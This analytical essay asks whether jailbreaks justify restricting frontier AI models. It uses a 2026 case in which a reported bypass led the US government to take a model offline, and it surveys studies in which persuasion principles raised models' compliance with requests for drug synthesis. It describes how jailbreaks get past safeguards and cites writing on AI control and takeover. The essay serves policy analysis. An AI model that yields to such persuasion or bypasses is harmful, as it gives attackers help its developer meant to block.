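# Does a jailbreak justify restricting access to a frontier AI model?

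## What is a jailbreak, and what would it have to show to justify restricting access?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its developer meant to block. Governments worry about jailbreaks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, because some can do work in biology and computer security that would be dangerous if misused. In June 2026, the US government's response to a reported jailbreak took a frontier model, Claude Fable 5, offline for all users. Whether a jailbreak can justify such a step depends on what it proves, which depends on how developers protect their models.

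### How developers protect a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text, and some of what it learns can be used to do harm. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text, but they cannot be sure of catching all of it, and often they do not want to remove it all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of programming, where customers pay for a model that writes good code and an attacker can use the same skill. So developers leave much of the capability in place and add safeguards, which are several layers of measures meant to prevent its misuse.

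Refusal training changes the model itself. Human raters score the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also attack their own models, collect the attacks that succeed and train the model to resist them. This makes the model very likely to refuse dangerous requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in an internal set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

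A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It sometimes blocks harmless ones and misses harmful ones, so the developer has to decide which mistake to prefer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that it set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user whose request falls inside the margin gets an answer from a less capable model.

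In monitoring, automated systems and staff review records of use, often after the conversation has ended, to find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company required 30-day retention of customer data when it launched the model, partly for this purpose.

Account controls apply to individual users. A developer can ban an account or leave it open with tighter limits. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

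Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and they often draw it as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with one slice covering the holes in the next. The layers cover for each other only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and an input that gets past refusal training may well get past a classifier too. By the time a jailbreak produces an answer, it has already got past both, and only monitoring and account controls remain. These can still stop an attacker who needs the model's help for weeks, but they come too late to stop one who needs only a single answer.

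### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks exist because a model and its classifiers learn the line between permitted and prohibited requests from examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that no line learned this way is exact, so some prohibited requests will always get through.

Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they unblock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. One from the early days of ChatGPT, which users called "Do Anything Now", worked on questions about computer attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and on requests for prohibited sexual content. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Anthropic adds a category below both, the minor jailbreak, which gets an answer from inside the safety margin,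 so the answer was probably harmless anyway.

People in the field use the word "jailbreak" differently. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, developers tend to reserve it for a complete and reliable defeat of the safeguards, while security researchers apply it to any method that produces output the developer meant to restrict. Developers sometimes use the broader sense too, since Anthropic has a category of minor jailbreaks. A headline that reports a jailbreak may therefore refer to anything from a harmless answer to the loss of all the model's safeguards.

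The line between allowed and blocked requests also changes over time. At its launch, Fable 5 blocked many requests to look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the model's successor, says that users may now use it to find such weaknesses, but not to write code that exploits them. Some output that required a jailbreak in June was therefore available through an ordinary request a few months later.

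### What a model can do and what its safeguards let through

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Any difference in what the two will do for a user comes from the safeguards.

Evaluators can measure capability and safeguards separately. They test a version of the model that refuses nothing to learn what it can do, then test the public version to learn how much of that the safeguards block. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that either result alone is misleading and works through the four combinations of results.

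| | The public version reliably refuses dangerous requests | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **The model has a dangerous capability** | May be safe if the developer keeps control of access; unsafe to release for download | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

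A successful jailbreak suggests that a model belongs in a column further to the right than its developer had claimed, though a narrow jailbreak suggests this less strongly than a universal one. To determine the model's row, somebody has to examine what it produced or test the version without refusals. Depending on the row, the same bypass can be anything from an embarrassment to an emergency.

### Hazardous information and what it adds

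In this debate, hazardous information means information or practical help that would make it easier to cause serious harm. Much of it is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protective and harmful purposes.

In biology, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so their questions can resemble those of someone planning a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this resemblance, and Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give such actors significant help. Outside experts have a similar concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, which warns that frontier AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This is expert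 judgement, which carries less weight than a measurement would.

In computer security the standard case is the vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them and attackers to break in, but both search in much the same way. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) is closer to causing harm, although professionals whom companies hire to test their defences also do it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders; high-risk dual use, which includes exploit development; low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; and benign work such as debugging. Whether a request in the high-risk group is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and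 the text of a request seldom establishes either.

Whether hazardous output matters also depends on what an attacker could do without it. Three terms cover this.

- Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model. Researchers measure it with an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without.
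- The baseline is the set of tools, people and information that an attacker would have without the model in question. It shifts over time: a model that found the notorious Log4Shell flaw before anyone else would have given attackers a great deal, whereas today every scanner detects it.
- Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the baseline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, caution that small additions, release after release, can amount to a substantial increase in overall risk.

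### The possible restrictions

"Restricting access" covers measures of very different weight. From the mildest to the strongest:

1. Patching. The developer retrains a classifier, or the model, so that the reported technique stops working, and everyone keeps access. Anthropic's patch for the bypass reported in June blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's count, and raises more false alarms during routine coding.
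2. Wider blocking. The developer enlarges the safety margin or closes off a whole subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked; when it narrowed the classifier in August 2026, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, which gives an idea of how much harmless use the first version had caught.
3. Identity checks. The developer gives the fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI opened Astra's full cyber capabilities at first to a small group of testers, which according to Fortune (2026) includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.
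4. Limits by nationality. The rule excludes people by citizenship, whatever their purpose and however well the developer knows them. The US directive of June 2026 took this form.
5. Withdrawal for everyone.

CNAS recommends a similar ladder, without the step for nationality, and wants the government to choose the step based on the assessed risk. The ladder depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

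### The argument for restriction

The argument that the government should restrict a model because someone jailbroke it has five premises, which its proponents seldom state.

1. Bypass: someone got past the model's safeguards.
2. Hazard: the output they obtained is hazardous.
3. Uplift: that output adds to what attackers already have.
4. Containment: restricting access would keep the added help from attackers.
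5. Cost: the harm that the restriction prevents exceeds the harm it does.

If all five hold, there is a good case for the restriction. The middle three determine how much harm there is to prevent. The harm prevented is roughly the marginal risk multiplied by the share of that risk the restriction removes. If either is zero, the restriction prevents no harm, even if the jailbreak is impressive.

A demonstration is enough to establish the bypass premise if others can reproduce it and agree that the developer meant to block the behaviour, but it establishes none of the other four premises. If the bypass premise alone justified restricting access, it would justify restricting every frontier model, since no developer claims its safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic made this point in its statement on the directive, writing that such a standard would in effect halt new releases across the industry.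 The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but CNAS, which wants a stronger government process for handling jailbreaks, also holds that all models are vulnerable in principle. One could accept this consequence and argue that models above some level of capability should not be on general release at all, but then the reason to restrict access would be the models' capability, which the jailbreak only drew attention to.

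A jailbreak's output does not establish the hazard premise by itself, because text that alarms a layman may be wrong, incomplete or commonplace. A specialist has to check that the instructions would work or that the software flaw is real and serious. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks gives a lower score to a technique that produces many answers of which only some are good, because the attacker then has to pick out the good ones, which takes the expertise he wanted from the model.

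Evidence for the uplift premise has to come from outside the jailbroken model. Evaluators can give the same task to older models, rival models and ordinary tools, which takes days and shows whether the output was available elsewhere. Only an uplift study with human participants, which takes much longer, shows whether people can do anything more with the output.

The containment premise concerns the alternatives available to attackers. An attacker who loses access to one model may switch to another, use an open-weight model downloaded months ago, or borrow the account of someone who passed the identity check. Each restriction also leaves its own gap. A patch stops one technique but not similar ones that haven't been discovered, and a limit by nationality doesn't stop domestic criminals.

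The cost premise has to count what legitimate users lose, and in a dual-use field some of those users defend against the attacks in question. The strength of evidence needed depends on how restrictive the measure is. Legitimate users lose so little from a patch that a plausible suspicion of hazard and uplift can justify it, and developers patch routinely on that basis. Withdrawal takes the model away from every user to stop a few, so it needs correspondingly firm evidence on the other premises. Governments may have to decide before they have that evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

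## What happened when a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By the night of 12 June, the model was offline for every user because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep it from foreign nationals. It stayed offline until 1 July. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. Officials thought the jailbreak could get past the only safeguard between the public and a powerful hacking tool, but Anthropic and many security experts thought it showed the model doing routine work that older models could already do.

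### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. According to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws.

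Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique because its safeguards block such uses. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs.

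### From release to shutdown

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic says the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

On the day of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced that his team had built its own jailbreak within hours of getting access. It obtained malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days of work it sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE, in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), quotes him as claiming "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, but could not establish whether his finding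 played any part in the order.

Amazon's researchers, who were also testing the model, got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic had meant the safeguards to block such requests. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on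 the model.

According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that all five had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Axios reports the calls but not the workaround, and Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

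According to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up past the deadline. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why a limit on foreign nationals became a withdrawal for everyone

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. This letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

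Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending prompts to a model and reading its replies counts as receiving the technology, since the user never sees the model's parameters or code. But Lutnick treated it that way in his letter, so the order covered everyone in the country who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's staff.

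The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone, including US citizens, whom the order did not cover. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, but those organisations also employ foreign nationals.

The total shutdown was probably no accident of drafting, because officials had asked for exactly that a few hours before the letter arrived.

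### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts they cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. His letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, presumably because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

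On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners.

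Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up with the wrong users. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, though the new classifier is the obvious candidate.

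### The government's case

The formal reason in Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks that finding has a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities, but calls a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The letter did not explain what military intelligence users would do with the models.

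David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the fuller case in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he began by saying that the warning came from a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic. Amazon fits that description well. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a panic about its models, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

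Sacks then cited Anthropic's own warnings against it. He wrote that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and that only the guardrails separated the consumer product from that weapon, so a bypass that let people operate it was hard to describe as anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Independent tests support placing Mythos that high. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which AISI tests hacking ability. AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 further strengthens the argument because it extended to multi-step malicious tasks, while the published accounts of Amazon's report describe only the discovery of flaws and one demonstration.

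Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the export control after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Nolan reports that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort.

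People close to Anthropic deny this. They told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a demand to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Amazon had already reported the bypass to Anthropic, so the company could probably guess what officials were worried about. But while Anthropic could switch the model off in 90 minutes, it needed far longer to repair the safeguards, and it did not announce the new classifier until 30 June.

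Semafor's unnamed sources made a more alarming but less well-supported claim that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. In Nolan's summary, the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found, but Tom's Hardware reported that the group reached Mythos itself, which is a different kind of breach. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak.

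Critics suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the order. Sacks denied any connection. Officials also had security grievances that predated the jailbreak. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, among them a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI also came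 under government pressure that month and delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Anthropic's tests and the experts' reply

Anthropic responded by testing other models on the same tasks. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. It then asked eight models to produce the one exploit demonstration, and all of them did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic had already said in its first statement that publicly available models could find the flaws without any bypass.

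If these results are right, an attacker using Amazon's technique would have gained nothing from that output that he could not get elsewhere. But the tests cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Some were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The flaws are therefore poor evidence of danger, and an equally poor test of how much better Fable 5 might do than competing models on harder, unfamiliar software.

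Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to read the report. She designed the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used publicly available code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that turning the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs took several manual steps. She saw only the ordinary defensive work of finding a flaw, repairing it and checking the repair. She argues that this was not a bypass and that any attempt to stop it would make the model worse at defence.

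Her description of the work is credible, but her claim that there was no bypass is harder to accept, because she also says Fable 5 at first refused to review the code for security problems. Kahn adds that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for ways in. The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defence, since the company classes exploit development as high-risk. It is easier to defend that output on the grounds that a weak model could produce it too.

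On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. More than 80 people signed it at first, and about 100 had signed by the following day, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that AI systems had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. According to SC Media, they also argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability.

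The signers work with these tools every day, so their testimony about what other models can do deserves weight. It also contradicts Anthropic, which markets Mythos 5 as better than any other model at this work. Even Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could build autonomous attacks, which implies that Fable 5 could not.

### Who had seen the evidence

Very few people had read Amazon's report. Amazon had given it to officials, but Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company worked from a report it believed was the same one. Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and she wrote that her fellow signers had not. On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, CNAS still described the vulnerability's severity as contested.

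On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. He answered that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessments.

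CAISI's only reported verdict favours Anthropic, but it comes from Anthropic's own summary. The company writes that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order, though strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls confirms that officials came to find the risk acceptable, but not that the other models matched Fable 5.

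There is little independent support for the comparison. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had demonstrated taking over a machine with ransomware using a less capable Claude model. That suggests older models can do real damage, but he was not repeating Amazon's tasks. Anyone who had the report could repeat them cheaply, because most of the models Anthropic tested were on public sale.

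### Where the two sides disagreed

The dispute is fairly narrow when set against the five premises of the argument for restriction. Moussouris preferred a different term for Amazon's technique, but Anthropic accepted that it had got past a safeguard and trained a classifier to stop it. The bypass premise therefore holds, but only for a narrow jailbreak. Fox Business reported that testers had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. If true, that would make the jailbreak a broad one, but nobody has published evidence for it, and Stamos said Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search a whole operating system for flaws.

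The two sides argued about hazard. Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities, and the signers replied that reviewing code is defensive. Both descriptions can be true of dual-use work, and in practice each side based its view of the danger on what other models could do. The order's critics raised most of the points about containment and the harm of restricting access, noting that attackers could turn to other models and that defenders were losing a good tool. Officials said little publicly about either premise. Their complaints about Anthropic's attitude don't fall under any of the five premises, but they are relevant to the choice of measure, because a government that does not trust a developer to patch a fault has fewer mild options.

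The remaining disagreement was about uplift. Officials held that Fable 5 put a capability no other model offered within attackers' reach, while Anthropic held that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they lacked. The two sides were making different comparisons. Officials compared the underlying model with its rivals, and by Anthropic's own account it was the best hacking model in existence. Anthropic compared the output of one jailbreak with the output of other models and found no difference. Both can be correct, because a narrow jailbreak may expose only a small part of what a model can do, and other models may be able to do that part too.

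The officials' comparison justified the order only if Amazon's technique, or something close to it, could give access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Testers could have checked this by applying the technique to difficult, unfamiliar software and running rival models on the same tasks. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published such a test. The evidence about the output Amazon obtained favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic itself. AISI's work is the best reason to think a determined attacker might have got further.

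## Is jailbreaking a model like persuading a human expert to reveal information?

Critics of the Fable 5 order argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Another objection to such orders would apply even if the output had been useful to attackers. A stranger might talk any human expert into sharing dangerous knowledge. For example, a con man could pose as a retired chemist's colleague, flatter her or invent an emergency, and get instructions she would never knowingly give a criminal. Nobody concludes from this that chemists should have no contact with the public. If a jailbreak is the same kind of trick, it would seem to be no reason to keep the public away from a model.

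The comparison has no standard published version, so its premises have to be partly reconstructed. It combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

- Responsibility: when someone deceives an expert into helping with a crime, the deceiver is to blame. The blame for jailbroken help therefore falls on the person who did the jailbreaking.
- Danger: society does not treat an expert as a public danger merely because someone could persuade her to help, so it should not treat a model that way either.
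- Control: a jailbreak shows a person steering a model, so it is evidence that people can control models.

The argument for restriction fails if the danger claim is true. A government could accept the other two claims and still restrict the model.

### Who is to blame for a jailbreak

If a man lies to a chemist to learn how to make a bomb, criminal law treats him as the culprit, while the chemist who believed an innocent story has committed no crime. By the same standard, most of the blame for help obtained through a jailbreak belongs to the user, who knew the developer meant the model to refuse and sought the help anyway. The model can't be blamed, since it is not a legal person and no court can punish it.

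The developer is harder to excuse than the chemist because it expects the deception. Its position is closer to a pharmacist's. Federal rules on controlled drugs make the doctor responsible for writing a proper prescription but also place a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills it. A pharmacist who once accepts an excellent forgery has a good excuse, but one who knows that forgers come in every day and still checks nothing has very little excuse. Developers know that attackers will test a new model at once, and the UK's AI Security Institute had a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. A developer's share of the blame depends on how strong its safeguards were and how quickly it repaired them.

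Governments can restrict access to something without finding anyone at fault. US law requires buyers of explosives to hold a licence or permit, which does not imply that the manufacturers are guilty of bombings. The responsibility claim is largely correct, and it matters when prosecutors or victims decide whom to pursue, but it is little help in deciding who should be able to use a model.

### Who is in control of a jailbroken model

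The control claim comes from a debate about whether people will lose control of AI altogether. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. They argue that it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". On this view, a developer who trains a model to refuse to write insults and a user who words a request so that it writes one anyway are both controlling the model, which usually does what the more recent of them wanted and never pursues an aim of its own.

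The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, gave a much more pessimistic reply, although he did not discuss jailbreaks. He argued that an AI takeover would remain likely even if the technical problem of controlling AI had an easy solution, because some people would not use it. Some would want an AI that pursues a goal such as winning a war or making money at any cost, and others would build one just to see what happened. He also objected that the essay draws its evidence from current language models, which may be a poor guide to AI trained in other ways, such as systems that keep learning while in use. His first point also applies to jailbreaks, because the safety of a model that anyone can steer depends on the people who steer it.

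Another researcher, Sam Marks, did answer the sentence about jailbreaks in a comment on Byrnes's post. He gave the example of a developer who wants a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input. He argued that if a user can get the model to produce some with a little pressure, the developer has failed, even though the user got what they wanted. A second commenter defended Belrose and Pope, arguing that humans are still in control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

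These positions are compatible because they concern control by different people. Belrose and Pope were worried about an AI that escapes everyone's control, and a jailbreak isn't evidence of that, because the model is still following a person's instructions. A government deciding on access needs to know whether the developer's limits hold when a user tries to get around them, and a jailbreak is evidence that they don't. The control claim therefore counts in favour of restricting access to a model with a dangerous capability.

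### Do models respond to persuasion as people do?

The danger claim assumes that models and experts give way for similar reasons and to a similar degree. A group led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has tested part of this assumption by checking whether techniques known to persuade people also work on language models. The experiments use seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is a member of the group: authority (people defer to experts), commitment (they like to act consistently with what they have already done), liking, reciprocity (they return favours), scarcity (they want what may soon run out), social proof (they do as others do) and unity (they favour members of their own group).

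In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether principles of persuasion made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more likely to comply with requests that such models usually refuse. In 28,000 conversations, they asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone, and they ran every version 1,000 times. A language model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied, and the researchers checked a sample of the judgements by hand. Compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

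The group now calls that study preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different class, such as opioids, stimulants and anabolic steroids. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, and graded the answers as refusals, partial help or full help. With persuasion, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of those 21 increases were statistically significant.

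The table shows how often the models complied, first with the control prompt and then with the persuasive one.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six regulated substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
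| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

Some effects were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about the steroid from 6% to 66%.

The researchers do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their best explanation is that models learn from text in which people often defer to experts, return favours and make exceptions for family. Human raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which probably strengthens the same habits.

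These results support one part of the danger claim. Ordinary persuasion worked on models from three developers, and Lennart Meincke, the lead author, told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely. Officials therefore learn little about a particular model from hearing that someone persuaded it to comply, just as they would learn little about a chemist from hearing that she once fell for a lie. The results also make jailbreaks more worrying in one respect, because they suggest that people with no technical skill can sometimes get past a refusal.

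But the likeness is weaker than one might infer from the headline figures. In the 2025 study, compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from under 1% to almost 100% across the seven control prompts, none of which used persuasion. A chemist's willingness to answer would hardly vary that much between neutral wordings of the same question. Much of a model's compliance seems to depend on wording that would make no difference to a person. Meincke and colleagues warn that small changes to their prompts might produce different results. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of persuasion fell from about 39 percentage points to 28.

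GPT-4o mini was also far easier to persuade than people are. The effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. The newer models resisted better, with an average rise of 16 points, and they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. However, the researchers did not put the same requests to chemists, so these experiments do not prove that a model is no easier to persuade than a chemist.

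Other human weaknesses may not carry over at all. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that psychologists' findings about people hold for some models and not for others, so researchers have to test them one at a time. Some jailbreaks do not resemble persuasion, because they exploit a quirk of one model, for instance with text that would mean nothing to a human reader.

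The experiments also provide little evidence about the most dangerous requests. For the 2026 study, the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes, but not always, helped with. This left room to measure an effect, but it means the study shows that persuasion can tip borderline decisions, without establishing that it can obtain help that models consistently refuse. The researchers graded answers on how specific they were, which does not establish that anyone could follow the instructions successfully. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for the bypass premise of the argument for restriction, but almost no evidence for the hazard or uplift premises.

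### Legal limits on human experts

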